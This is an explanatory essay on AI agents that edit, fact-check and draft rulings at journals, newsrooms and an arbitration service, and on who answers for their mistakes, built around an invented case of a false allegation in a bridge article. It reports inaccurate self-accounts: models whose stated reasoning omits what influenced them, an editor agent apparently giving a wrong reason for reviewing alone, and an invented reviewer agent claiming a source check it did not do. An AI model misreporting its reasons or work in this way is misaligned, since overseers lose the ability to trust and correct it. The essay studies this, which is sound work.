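# Institutions staffed or run by AI agents: who answers for editorial decisions, and how standing is earned and lost

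## What it means for AI agents to edit, check and judge

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools and permissions that let it carry out a task in several steps. A few journals, newsrooms and dispute-resolution bodies now use agents to choose what to publish, check it for errors, or draft rulings, which editors, referees and arbitrators used to do. Jindex, a database of news projects that run on agents, lists only about thirty worldwide, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026), an Arabic account of Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026).

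Several people and companies have a role in each agent's work. The model provider is the company that trained the language model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up, runs it and can change or stop it. An overseer is a human whose job is to check, override or stop the agent's decisions. When a decision turns out to be wrong, it is often unclear which of them should answer for it, or whether the agent itself could.

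### Three kinds of role

Editing means making editorial decisions: accepting, rejecting, altering, ranking, correcting or withdrawing a text. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* describes an example from February 2026. Mediahuis, a Belgium-based publisher of about 25 newspapers and sites, is trying out "commissioning agents" that read a feed from parliaments, wire agencies, companies and politicians and pick the stories that suit each title's readers. The agents make this editorial choice before any article exists.

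Quality control means looking for faults in a text that someone else has chosen or written. In the same trial, after a writing agent finishes a story, a legal agent and a fact-checking agent each read it and report any concerns. A human then reviews the story and publishes it. The checkers at Mediahuis raise warnings, while other operators let a checking agent block a text, which brings the role close to editing.

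Adjudication means deciding a dispute between parties, or a complaint against an earlier decision. AAA-ICDR, the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, describes the steps. The system analyses the parties' position statements, extracts their claims and writes a summary of the case, which both parties check for accuracy. A human arbitrator considers the summary and the parties' comments, then directs the system to produce a legal analysis and a draft award. The human revises the draft and issues the final decision.

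The United Nations University's *From Months to Days* describes a paper-review system at the university in which AI agents fill all three roles. Editor agents merge specialist assessments into one review with a recommendation, fact-checker agents search the literature to test claims such as "first study", and judge agents choose between assessments when the underlying models disagree. The judge agents adjudicate only in a limited sense, because the disagreement is between models and nobody with a stake in it gets a hearing.

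Editing, checking and judging are worth keeping apart because mistakes look different in each. Someone can test a checker by planting errors and counting how many it misses. An editor's decision to put a story on the front page often has no right answer to score it against. An agent judging a dispute can reach the right result and still treat a party unfairly by ignoring half of its evidence.

### Four arrangements between agents and humans

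An agent's role does not determine how much a human does. An agent that edits may only advise, or it may publish by itself and wait for objections. Four institutions illustrate the range. The Generative Economic Review describes its rules in *Generative Knowledge* (2026), a mission statement whose listed author is an AI agent. The statement is decent evidence of what the journal says its rules are, but poor evidence of how well those rules work. The law firm Gowling WLG gives the starting date and conditions for the second institution, the AI arbitrator. The third, the agent-run Agentic Journal of Political Science, explains how it works in its *Review process*. Arab48 describes the fourth, the Italian news site Redazione Zero.

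| Arrangement | A current example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The agent advises and a human decides | Generative Economic Review: three AI reviewers (an optimist, a skeptic and a neutral reader) report, and one human editor accepts, rejects or asks for revision | Mission statement of 17 May 2026 |
| The agent decides and a human signs | AAA-ICDR: the AI arbitrator drafts the award; a human arbitrator reviews, validates and signs it | Cases begun after 3 November 2025, if both parties opt in |
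| The agent decides and a human may step in later | Agentic Journal of Political Science: agents decide; the operator can override them on request, but rarely does | Newest listed paper 6 June 2026 |
| No human acts until someone complains | Redazione Zero: agents publish without human review; the publisher rules on objections, with a reply promised in 48 hours | Press account of 19 October 2026 |

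The boundary between the first two rows is not sharp. The AI arbitrator belongs in the second row because it drafts a complete award before the human approves anything. The arbitration body would probably disagree, since it holds that the award "remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's", and the human may edit or rewrite any part of it. But as Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out, the body has published no firm guidance on how deeply the human must review the submissions or the draft. An arbitrator who skims the draft and signs it has let the agent decide, yet the award could look identical to one from an arbitrator who worked through the evidence afresh and treated the draft as advice. JAPS, another agent-run journal, is also hard to place, because its agents make "editorial recommendations" and a human editor "approves publication", which could describe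 either row.

The doubt has already had practical effects. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the text contains no glaring fabrications. A human signature therefore shows who accepted a decision but is weaker evidence of who made it.

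The last two rows are also similar, since the political science journal's operator normally steps in only when someone asks. They differ mainly in that Redazione Zero's publisher promises to answer every objection.

### Accountability as a relationship

People use "accountability" to mean almost anything good about an institution. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the word. A narrow definition is more useful here because it lets an observer check whether a particular decision-maker is accountable.

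The best-known narrow definition comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. For Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is a specific person or body that can call for an account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional association or a journalist. The relationship counts as accountability when all of the following hold:

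- the actor has an obligation, formal or informal, to explain and justify its conduct to the forum;
- the forum can ask questions and pass judgement;
- the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about the third condition, the possibility of consequences, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from giving out information without commitment. The consequences do not have to follow or be punishments. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot impose one and still win redress for people, and because forums also reward good conduct. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

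On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. JAPS publishes its datasets, peer reviews, editorial decisions and even the definitions of its agents. That is more than most human journals disclose, and it would give any forum plenty of material for examining a decision. But publishing the record does not oblige anyone to read it, question the journal about it or act on the answer. Control also differs from accountability, because an operator can control an agent by rewriting its instructions without anyone explaining or justifying anything.

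Bovens was writing about European officials and public agencies, so his definition needs some care when applied to a small private publisher. Ministers answer to parliaments, courts, auditors, professional bodies and the press at the same time, each with different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. A journal with no parent university and few readers may have too few forums to answer to. A court will hear a case against it if someone can afford to bring one, but there may be no other forum with any power over it.

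The other difficulty Bovens describes, the problem of many hands (the phrase is older), applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Policies pass through so many desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Forums can respond in four ways. They can hold the whole organisation to account. They can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame outside and pursues subordinates inside. They can pick any member to answer for everyone, which is quick and usually unfair. Or they can judge each individual by his or her own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate. A chain of agents adds contributors who are not people, so judging individuals becomes harder as agents do more of the work.

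### Who decided, who explains, who repairs

Much confusion about AI agents comes from treating three questions as one: who made the decision, who must explain it, and who must repair any harm it causes.

The first is a factual question about causes. Causing something does not by itself create a duty to answer for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves an empty seat, two strangers meet across it, and they later marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage but does not have to explain it to anyone. An agent can likewise be the cause of an acceptance, because the article would not have appeared without its output, while someone else has the duty to explain the decision.

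Answerability, the duty to answer for a result, depends on roles and rules, and organisations already separate it from doing the work. In a common management chart, several people may share responsibility for carrying out a task, but exactly one has yes-or-no authority over it and answers for the result. In publishing, editorial responsibility means that a named person or organisation agrees in advance to answer for what appears. The publisher of Redazione Zero has accepted this responsibility. His agents write and publish, but he decides on corrections himself and has said that the agents have no authority to rule on their own mistakes. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that accountability must in general rest with identifiable human or organisational operators, because an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent at will.

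Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of repair, taken from work on social accountability: redress, which corrects the error or achieves the intended result by other means; sanctions on those responsible; financial compensation; and a guarantee that the error will not recur. Different parties can supply them. Only someone who controls the website can correct an article, and compensation must come from someone with money or insurance. Preventing a repetition may require the operator to change an agent's instructions or the model provider to change the model. A person who explains the error fully and honestly may be unable to provide any of these.

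### Standing and credibility

Standing is the permission to hold a role and the weight the holder's decisions carry in it. Credibility is how far others have good reason to rely on someone's judgement. An institution can grant standing by changing a setting, but it cannot grant credibility, which depends on how good the judgement is and what evidence others have of that.

The arbitration body, for example, planned a "Resolution Simulator" alongside its AI arbitrator. According to Lerner, the simulator uses the same AI reasoning to generate mock decisions for a single party that wants to try out its case. If that reasoning is reliable enough to draft a construction award, it is presumably about as reliable when it simulates one for a similar dispute. The two products should therefore have much the same credibility, but their standing differs because the simulator's output binds nobody.

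Standing without credibility is the more worrying case. Agents4Science, which used AI agents as both authors and reviewers, showed that agents can fill these roles, but showing that anyone should rely on their work takes separate evidence. Törnberg proposes making editorial authority conditional on demonstrated performance, and has built this principle into MoltJournal, his experimental journal for research agents. The distinction between standing and credibility also applies to people, since a human overseer may have full power to stop an agent but little ability to tell when to do so.

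### The running case: an article about a footbridge

The following case is invented. *Structures in Service* is a small journal about the failure and repair of bridges and buildings. A company of five people publishes it and operates its editor agent and two reviewer agents, which all run on the same model from the same provider. A retired structural engineer works six hours a week as the overseer. An article goes online the morning after the editor agent accepts it, and the overseer may hold or withdraw it at any time. This is the third arrangement in the table.

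In March a consultant submits an article about a footbridge that a city closed after a bearing cracked. The author writes that Hanne Lund, an engineer, approved the bearing design after a colleague warned her it would fail, and cites page 41 of a public inquiry's report. The claim is false. Page 41 records a warning and an approval, but it names a different engineer, and Lund had left the project seven months earlier. The author worked from old notes, believed the claim and did not reopen the report.

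The first reviewer agent is instructed to check methods and calculations, and has the article but no web access. It finds an error in a unit of measurement, recommends acceptance and does not mention Lund. The second reviewer agent is instructed to check sources and can search the web. It retrieves the inquiry's four-page summary, which describes the approval but names no one, and marks the claim "supported by source" without ever opening page 41.

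The editor agent receives both reviews. Its instructions require it to alert the overseer to any allegation against a living person, so it sends an alert with the note "names a living person; source confirmed". It then accepts the article. The material it received doesn't show which document the second reviewer agent had read.

The overseer has 31 decisions in her queue that week, and nine carry the same kind of alert. She reads "source confirmed" and leaves the article alone, though she does not know how the source check works. She knows she can stop the article, but also that none of the similar alerts she has followed up in the past year led to a correction.

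The company wrote the agents' instructions and the wording of the alert. In January it had tested the second reviewer agent on 40 articles, each with a wrong citation that the company had planted. The agent caught 34 and missed six, each time after reading a summary instead of the cited page. The company scheduled a fix for April, kept using the agent and did not tell the overseer. The model provider knows nothing about the journal. In its documentation, it warns customers that the model sometimes attributes statements or actions to the wrong person, and advises them to check such claims.

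The journal's website lists the editor agent as "editor" and names the overseer under "human oversight", but it does not identify who is responsible for the content.

Nine days after publication, a client asks Lund about the article and postpones a contract with her. Lund writes to the journal the same evening. She asks who decided to print the sentence and why anyone thought it was true. She also asks for a correction and compensation for what the delay has cost her. Her message goes to the journal's general inbox, which the editor agent sorts.

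## How an editorial decision passes through agents, and what record it leaves

Hanne Lund has asked who decided to print the sentence about her and why anyone thought it was true. Whether *Structures in Service* can answer depends on the steps the article went through and the record each step left. The Agentic Journal of Political Science is a useful example because it describes its procedure in detail and publishes the files behind most of its decisions. Outside people register and run the AI agents that write and review its papers, and the journal's operator runs the editor agent.

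### Four checks before review

The editor agent runs twice a day, at about 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and applies four checks to each waiting manuscript. It rejects any paper that fails one, with a short reason tag, and no reviewer sees that paper.

1. A subagent, which is a helper that the editor agent starts for a single task, scores the manuscript against a published rubric (a list of criteria). It considers whether the argument is coherent, whether the empirical strategy is defensible and whether the paper repeats published work.
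2. The editor agent unpacks the author's code and data in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It runs the code and compares the results with the main numbers in the paper.
3. The editor agent looks up every citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three databases of scholarly works.
4. An automatic check compares the submission with the required format. The abstract may have at most 150 words, for example, and the copy for reviewers must not identify the author.

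Re-running the code is the most objective of these checks because it tests whether the numbers match within a set tolerance. The Agentic Journal of Political Science's *Submission guideline* limits the run to ten minutes and four gigabytes of memory. For longer analyses, authors supply a shorter script that reproduces only the headline numbers. A pass shows that the numbers checked come from the code, but the data may still be wrong or the method unsuitable. Purely theoretical papers are exempt from this check.

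The citation check tests whether a cited work exists, but not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. The footbridge article would pass if the databases listed the inquiry's report, because the report is real. If they did not list it, which is quite possible for a public inquiry, the check would flag a real source as probably invented.

The journal's pages also give inconsistent penalties. According to its account of the review process, the editor agent logs a warning for one citation that it can't find and rejects the paper for two or more. The submission guideline lists rejection as the penalty for citations that do not resolve, without mentioning an allowance for one. An author who wanted to contest a rejection would need to know which version of the rule was in the agent's instructions at the time.

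### Two reviewers, three days and a decision

If a paper passes, the editor agent picks two reviewer agents whose registered topics match it. A reviewer may not be an author of the paper or share an owner with an author. Each reviewer gets the anonymous copy and an instruction to find the weakest claim and propose evidence that would refute it.

According to the Agentic Journal of Political Science's *For Agents* page, a review contains a recommendation, the paper's weakest claim, the evidence that could falsify that claim, a full written assessment, and scores for novelty, methodology, writing, significance and reproducibility. The reviewer cannot change the review after submitting it.

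If a reviewer does not reply within three days, its invitation lapses and the editor agent asks another. If fewer than two outside agents are eligible, the editor agent uses reviewer agents from a reserve pool run by the journal's operator. The public record labels reviews from this pool. The pool helps avoid delays, but one operator may then have set up every agent that judged a paper.

A decision subagent then combines the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions, require major revisions, or reject it. The same reviewers check minor revisions, while a paper with major revisions goes through a new review cycle. The journal expects the whole process to take four or five days when reviewers respond promptly.

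One rule can override all of these agents when the paper is a replication, meaning that it repeats an earlier study's analysis to see whether the results hold. A replication must either mention an approved set of software tools or include a file recording that it reproduced the original results. Otherwise the system rejects it, whatever the reviewers recommended. An author who honestly found that a study failed to replicate could not supply the file, so the paper would satisfy the rule only if it mentioned the approved tools. A rejection under this rule comes from a requirement somebody wrote beforehand, so the reviews alone would not explain it.

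The journal publishes every paper that reaches peer review, including those it rejects. With each manuscript it releases the code, every review, lapsed invitations, the decision letter and the history of changes to these files. The letter names the reviewer agents and summarises what each one wrote. Papers that fail the first four checks stay private. Authors have no formal appeal, but they can ask the operator to override a decision.

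### When one agent reviews and decides

If a paper receives no reviews within three days after the journal's desk checks, the editor agent reviews it and makes a decision based on that review. The record must then carry a "degraded mode" flag so readers know that the same agent reviewed the paper and decided on it. By policy, the editor agent also reviews replications, because the journal considers checking them largely mechanical.

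In May 2026 the agent comradeS (2026) submitted *[Replication] Verifying the formal model in Hirsch, Kastellec, and Taboni*, which re-derives ten results from a mathematical model of how higher courts reverse lower ones. It found that all ten hold, two of them with minor flags. The editor agent passed the paper at the desk, reviewed it, recommended acceptance and accepted it. The first sentence of the review discloses that the editor agent was standing in for an external reviewer, and the decision letter cites no other review. Readers can see the conflict of interest immediately, but they have only one opinion to rely on.

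The review's stated reason for this arrangement, that no eligible external reviewer was available, is harder to accept. Under the published policy, replications never go to external reviewers, so their availability should not have mattered. The fallback for missing reviewers does not explain the arrangement either, because it applies only after three days, and the editor agent completed the desk review and the decision on the same day, 8 May. The journal may have changed its rules since then, or the agent may have given the wrong reason for a decision that the policy allowed. The record shows the discrepancy but does not establish which of these happened.

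### How much the journal has published

On 9 June 2026 the Agentic Journal of Political Science's *Papers* page listed 31 papers. The journal had accepted 20 and rejected one, and ten were with the editor. The rejected paper, comradeS's *[Replication] The model is sound, the printed proposition is not*, is online in full, as the journal promises in its rules.

All 31 papers come from the same agent account, comradeS, and at least 26 are replications. Under the current policy, the editor agent would review those 26 by itself. The two-reviewer procedure, the most elaborate part of the chain, may therefore have been used very little.

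The list is also incomplete. Paper numbers run up to 46, so 15 are missing. Some of these are presumably desk rejections, which the journal keeps private, but an outsider can't tell how many or which check each paper failed. For the same reason, the 20 acceptances out of 21 visible decisions are weak evidence of how strict the journal is.

It is unclear whether the journal still functions. Papers were arriving as late as 6 June, but the latest listed decisions date from 20 May. The oldest paper in the queue had waited 18 days, compared with the normal four or five. The editor agent had apparently slowed down or stopped while the submission system kept working. The journal calls itself an alpha version, and for now its open files are more valuable than its output.

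### Newsrooms: approval before, correction after

News sites have less time for review. The Reuters Institute feature of October 2026 covers five outlets that give agents much of the work. The outlets differ most in when a person looks at a story.

At Redazione Zero, no human reviews stories before publication. According to Arab48, two agents, one running on an Anthropic model and the other on an OpenAI model, gather news independently each morning. The system selects stories and writes them according to a public charter. Separate verifying agents then check for errors and can block a story. An editor agent writes a column explaining the day's choices.

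The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules before publication and handles corrections and objections afterwards. The rules exclude crime and court reporting, forbid medical advice and normally require two independent sources. The ban on crime stories keeps the agents from reporting many accusations against named people, though it probably would not have blocked an article about a bridge bearing.

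*AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary that an AI writer drafted and Abu-Fadel edited, reports that Redazione Zero has published four corrections, one involving a misinterpreted fact-check. That is a small number for a site that publishes daily, and it could be because the site makes few errors or because few readers complain. The Reuters Institute did not independently audit the accuracy of any of the outlets.

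At RuntimeWire, an American technology site, a person decides whether to publish. Its founder, Ryan Merket, became known for a story about OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He noticed the disclosure in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, and gave it to his system. The system checked the speakers' identities against official documents and compared the disclosure with records of earlier incidents. Merket then decided to publish, and the first version appeared about six minutes after he supplied the material.

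In *Ryan Merket*, an interview with La Nación, Merket explains the scoop by crediting the tools with speed and reach, and himself with recognising the news, comparing it with the background and judging it ready. He may well have recognised the news himself. But research, drafting and approval took only six minutes, which left him little time to check much independently, so his approval must have relied heavily on what the system had found.

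Accounts of the episode differ on what he fed into the system. Arab48 mentions a transcript of the talk, while La Nación mentions a link to the live stream. The difference is trivial here, but it could matter a great deal in a dispute about a misquotation. A stored copy of the input would show which account is right.

Every RuntimeWire story carries Merket's byline, and he accepts editorial responsibility for all of them. The byline is weaker evidence of who did the work. Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* discusses an investigation called Parka. RuntimeWire labels it as Merket's original reporting but does not disclose whether he searched the underlying software files himself or used agents.

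The other outlets in the feature sort stories before a person sees them, or give every story to a person:

- Moj Kraj, a Croatian site covering more than 124 localities, scores its drafts automatically on qualities such as neutrality. Only 20 to 30 of about 100 daily drafts clear the threshold.
- Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona publishes routine summaries automatically. Its founder edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting.
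- Journal Métro in Montreal has one human employee, an editor who verifies each AI-generated draft before it appears.

In the Tucson arrangement, people review the stories where mistakes would do the most damage, so it depends on sorting the stories correctly. A road closure notice can look routine but name the contractor at fault, and someone or some rule has to flag that name before the notice reaches a human reviewer.

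### The AI arbitrator and the people affected

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator lets both parties correct its summary of the case before it drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and signs. The parties therefore see the system's interpretation of their case while the result can still change, an opportunity Lund never had.

If *Structures in Service* had sent Lund the sentence about her before publication, she could have replied that she had already left the project. Journals and newsrooms cannot consult everyone they mention, but they could consult the people they accuse of something serious.

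The parties, however, check only the summary. The legal analysis comes later, and only the arbitrator reviews that draft before it becomes the award. A careful arbitrator could catch an error of reasoning there. To show afterwards how much the arbitrator contributed, the association would have to keep the system's draft as well as the signed award.

The following table sets these chains beside the invented one.

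| Chain | Who can stop a decision before it takes effect | Who can undo it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Journal of Political Science | The editor agent and the automatic rules; reviewer agents only recommend | The operator, on request |
| Redazione Zero | The verifying agents | Salmeri |
| RuntimeWire | Merket | Merket |
| AI arbitrator | Either party, by declining to opt in; the human arbitrator, until signature | A court |
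| *Structures in Service* | The editor agent; the overseer, until the next morning | The overseer, at any time |

Naming a person in the middle column achieves little if that person has no chance to act. The overseer at *Structures in Service* works so few hours a week that some articles will already be public when she next opens her queue, because silence there counts as approval. Merket is in a stronger position because RuntimeWire holds each story until he acts on it.

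### What a usable record holds

A provenance record is the stored set of facts about which model, version, instructions and operator produced a decision. A reasonable test of such a record is whether someone who was absent at the time could work out from it what happened. That requires at least the following:

- the input, meaning the exact version of the text that each agent received and any document that it fetched;
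- the model and its version;
- the instructions and the rubric in force on that day;
- each agent's output in its original wording;
- the reasons that the agent gave;
- the operator;
- every person who could have intervened, with what that person saw and when.

The original wording matters because agents pass conclusions to one another without the evidence behind them. The second reviewer agent at *Structures in Service* wrote "supported by source", but in the alert to the overseer this became "source confirmed", which sounds firmer. Neither phrase identifies the source, and someone who kept only the alert could never find out that the agent had read a four-page summary.

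The record must hold the model's original answer, because nobody can count on producing it again. The provider may replace or withdraw the model, and even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on another day.

The political science journal meets much of this standard. The invitation to each reviewer contains the exact rubric, and the journal publishes reviews with their file history, so an alteration would leave a trace. (MoltJournal, the experimental journal mentioned earlier, keeps a public event log.) But the political science journal's entry for comradeS's replication gives claude-opus-4-7 as the model behind the paper and does not name the model behind the editor agent that accepted it. The form for submitting a review has no field for a model either.

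People state a model when they register a reviewer agent. The Agent Journal of Political Science takes these statements "at face value" and treats false ones as a matter of reputation. That may be tolerable for authors, since readers can judge their papers on the merits, but it is more serious for reviewers. Two reviewer agents with different names and owners might run on the same model and share its blind spots, and readers could not tell from the record.

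One easy improvement would be to require reviewer agents to quote the passages that support their verdicts, so that a person could check them in seconds. *Announcing the Open-Source Release of the Agentic Paper Review System* describes a United Nations University system in which a specialist agent reads the whole paper once for each criterion and backs its scores with evidence and direct quotes. Under such a rule, the second reviewer agent would have had to quote a passage in which the inquiry named Lund, and no such passage exists. The agent might still have invented a quotation or used an irrelevant one. Ordinary software can catch an invented quotation by searching for it in the source, and anyone who reads an irrelevant one will notice the problem.

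### Why a log is not an explanation

A full record contains two kinds of evidence, logged events and the agent's stated reasons. The software around the agent logs events, such as which web page the agent opened and when. The model generates the reasons as text, just as it generates the decision. They may describe what led to the decision, or they may be a plausible account that leaves out the real influence.

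In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

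On average, Claude acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length and detail of an explanation are poor grounds for trusting it.

These figures do not apply directly to editorial work. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. A hint also gives the model the answer, whereas an agent comparing an article with a long report may have to work through the comparison in its written reasoning, where more of it would be visible. The study still shows that an operator cannot assume that stated reasons are complete. For example, if an author's famous university swayed a reviewer agent, the agent's review might discuss only the methods.

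The same caution applies to Redazione Zero's daily column. It gives readers reasons for the site's choice of certain stories, which is more than many newspapers do. But the agent that writes the column does so after other agents have selected the stories. Its column could justify the day's selection sensibly without accurately describing how it was made.

Human editors also give reasons that miss the real influences on them, and nobody can repeat an editor's decision under the same conditions. An operator can test an agent's decision by copying the method of the hint experiment, changing one part of the input, running the agent many times with and without the change, and comparing the decisions. This gives better evidence about causes than asking the agent for its reasons. It works only if the operator has saved the input and instructions and the model provider still offers the same model.

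### The record for the footbridge article

Suppose that the company behind *Structures in Service* kept a complete record of its decision. It would look roughly like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The article as submitted in March. The second reviewer agent also opened the inquiry's four-page summary. No agent opened the full report. |
| Model | One model and version for all three agents, with the provider's name |
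| Instructions | First reviewer: check methods and calculations. Second reviewer: check sources. Editor: alert the overseer to any allegation against a living person. |
| Rubric | A label for each cited claim, with no field for the document or page that the agent read |
| Outputs | First reviewer: one wrong unit, recommends acceptance. Second reviewer: "supported by source". Editor: an alert, then acceptance. |
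| Stated reasons | The editor agent relied on two favourable reviews and a confirmed source |
| Operator | The company |
| Who could intervene | The overseer, who opened the alert and took no action. Her queue held 31 decisions, nine with the same kind of alert. |

This is enough to answer much of Lund's letter. The author wrote the false sentence, the editor agent accepted the article, and the overseer saw the alert and let the article stand. Anyone who thought the claim was true was relying on a check of the wrong document. The company could tell her this on the day it received her letter.

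Even a perfect log would leave some things unknown. The first reviewer agent did not mention Lund, and there is no way to tell from the log whether it overlooked the accusation or considered it and saw no problem. The log also records that the overseer opened the alert, but not what she took "source confirmed" to mean. Someone would have to ask her, and knowing how the story turned out could affect her answer.

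A record of one decision also leaves out what the company knew beforehand. The January test showed that the second reviewer agent relied on summaries, but the test is in a separate file that the record of the March decision doesn't refer to. Lund could read every entry in the table and conclude that no one could have foreseen the agent's mistake. To prevent this, the company would have to attach each agent's known faults to the record of every decision that agent takes part in.

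The record also does not establish who must answer to Lund. It lists the company as the operator, but the company has never publicly accepted editorial responsibility, and its legal duties do not depend on what it enters on a form.

The company could still investigate why the second reviewer agent approved the claim. It has the article and the instructions, so it can run the agent again, say 20 times with the summary and 20 times with page 41. If the agent approves the claim with the summary and rejects it with the page, reading the wrong document was probably the cause, and the fix planned for April is the right one. If the agent approves the claim even when given page 41, which names the other engineer, the fix will not prevent similar mistakes.

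## Whether an AI agent can itself be held to account

The journal's website lists the agent that accepted the footbridge article as "editor", so Hanne Lund might demand an explanation from the agent, as she could have from a human editor. Opinions differ on whether that makes sense. One view is that only people and organisations can answer for a decision, because an agent cannot accept responsibility or suffer a sanction. Another is that agents can partly answer for their decisions, because they can explain them, demand explanations from other agents and change their behaviour in response. The most ambitious proposal is to give agents legal duties or property of their own, so that they have something to lose if they are penalised.

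### Only a person can sign

In *The editor's signature* (2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in detail that responsibility should stay with people. He edits the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, so he is writing partly about his own job.

1. Scholarly communication involves several tasks: recording who made a claim first, certifying that the claim is credible, spreading it, preserving it and giving credit for it. Preprint servers, libraries and funders can do most of these. Certification is the journal's distinctive contribution.
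2. A journal certifies a claim when one or more accountable editors take responsibility for publishing it, although the evidence is incomplete. Floridi calls this act the editorial signature.
3. The signature has force for four reasons. A bad decision can damage the editor's reputation (answerability). She judges from inside a research community whose standards and disputes she knows (situated judgement). The journal has built up trust over decades (institutional trust). And she is willing to make a call that may prove wrong (responsibility under uncertainty).
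4. All of these except institutional trust need a human being. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, no place in a community and no real responsibility to bear.
5. AI can therefore take over the work around the signature, such as checking references, finding reviewers and drafting decision letters, but it cannot sign.

One objection is that the judgement is not really the editor's, because editors rely on reviewers to notice defects they would miss. Floridi accepts that peer review helps make the signature legitimate, but replies that the editor weighs the reviewers' objections against what the field knows and takes responsibility for the conclusion.

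The argument combines two separate claims, that agents cannot judge as well as an experienced editor and that they cannot bear responsibility however well they judge. Floridi says he would be wrong if AI learned to do the editor's synthesis within the next decade, but that would refute only the first claim. An agent with excellent judgement would still have nothing to lose, so the argument would be harder to refute if it relied only on the claim about responsibility. Journals that refuse to list AI tools as authors give much the same reason.

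By this standard, nobody certified the footbridge article. The editor agent accepted it but could not sign for it, the overseer let it through by doing nothing, and the company never named anyone as responsible for the content. The overseer's signature would not have helped much, because her six hours a week leave less than 12 minutes for each of her 31 decisions. Floridi estimates that an editor in his proposed journal would spend 90 minutes on each paper. At that rate, her decisions would take more than 46 hours.

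The company must still answer to Lund despite the missing signature. Floridi's argument concerns who can vouch for a claim before publication. The company wrote the agents' instructions and put them to work, and it can explain the decision, correct the article and pay her, whether or not anyone vouched for the claim.

### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict. Holding them responsible for those actions would be unjust, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. Society must therefore either do without such machines or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harms they cause.

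The agents at *Structures in Service* differ slightly from what Matthias had in mind, because their model does not keep learning from each article. They are still unpredictable, partly because the model is large and authors submit such varied texts. Nobody at the company could have predicted that the second reviewer agent would approve this particular claim about this engineer.

The main reply is that people can answer for choosing to put an unpredictable system to work. A dog owner can know that the dog bites without knowing which visitor it will bite. On this view, an operator needs to know what kinds of mistake are likely and how bad they could be, but does not need to predict each one.

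The reply works well against the company. The company could not predict the sentence about Lund, but its January test had already shown that the second reviewer agent habitually relied on summaries.

A more careful company would be a harder case. Suppose the agent had caught all 40 planted errors in that test, and the overseer knew the result and its limits. Catching all 40 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. The company would have knowingly accepted some risk in return for cheaper checking, so Lund could fairly ask it to pay for the damage, but it would be much less clear that anyone had done something wrong. The reply therefore mostly settles who should repair the harm, but it may leave nobody to blame. This also happens without AI, when people suffer accidents that are nobody's fault, and insurance often pays for them.

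### Agents that explain themselves to one another

Cranefield and Oren ask what an AI agent would need in order to take part in accountability itself, whereas most computer science research on accountability treats AI systems as things for humans to monitor and document. They say the agent must be able to work out what its obligations to explain require and meet them. It must also be able to give accounts, demand them from people or other agents, and use the exchange to improve.

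Cranefield and Oren borrow three phases of accountability from Schillemans: reporting, debate and judgement. These closely match Bovens's conditions. Cranefield and Oren point out that before these phases, the actor must choose what information to keep, and the forum must choose when to ask for an account. They also suggest that an exchange between agents could end with one sending the other a new plan.

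This could have helped Lund. When the second reviewer agent wrote "supported by source", the editor agent could have asked which document and page it had read. The reviewer had read a four-page summary that named no engineer. The editor agent could then have sent the reviewer back to page 41 before accepting the article. This would take little effort and happen before publication, when a correction harms nobody.

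It might not have worked. Both agents run on the same model, so the editor agent might have accepted the summary as good enough. The reviewer agent might also have misdescribed its own work, a risk that the hint experiment in the previous section illustrates.

Cranefield and Oren distinguish two historical ways of holding people to account. Elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to an assembly ten times a year, and a persuasive speech could save them, while the stewards of estates had to produce accounts that an auditor could check against clear standards. Because agents write persuasively, the auditor's method is a safer way to hold them to account. The editor agent should check the software's log to see which documents were opened, and use the reviewer agent's own explanation only as a guide to what to check.

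An agent that begins every task with the same instructions may also lose what it learned from the exchange. If the reviewer agent concludes that it should open the cited page in future, it will lose that lesson unless the software stores it or someone rewrites the instructions. Someone also has to review stored lessons, since the agent may draw the wrong one. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, so it is not yet known whether agents built this way make fewer mistakes.

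### What a sanction does to something that can be copied

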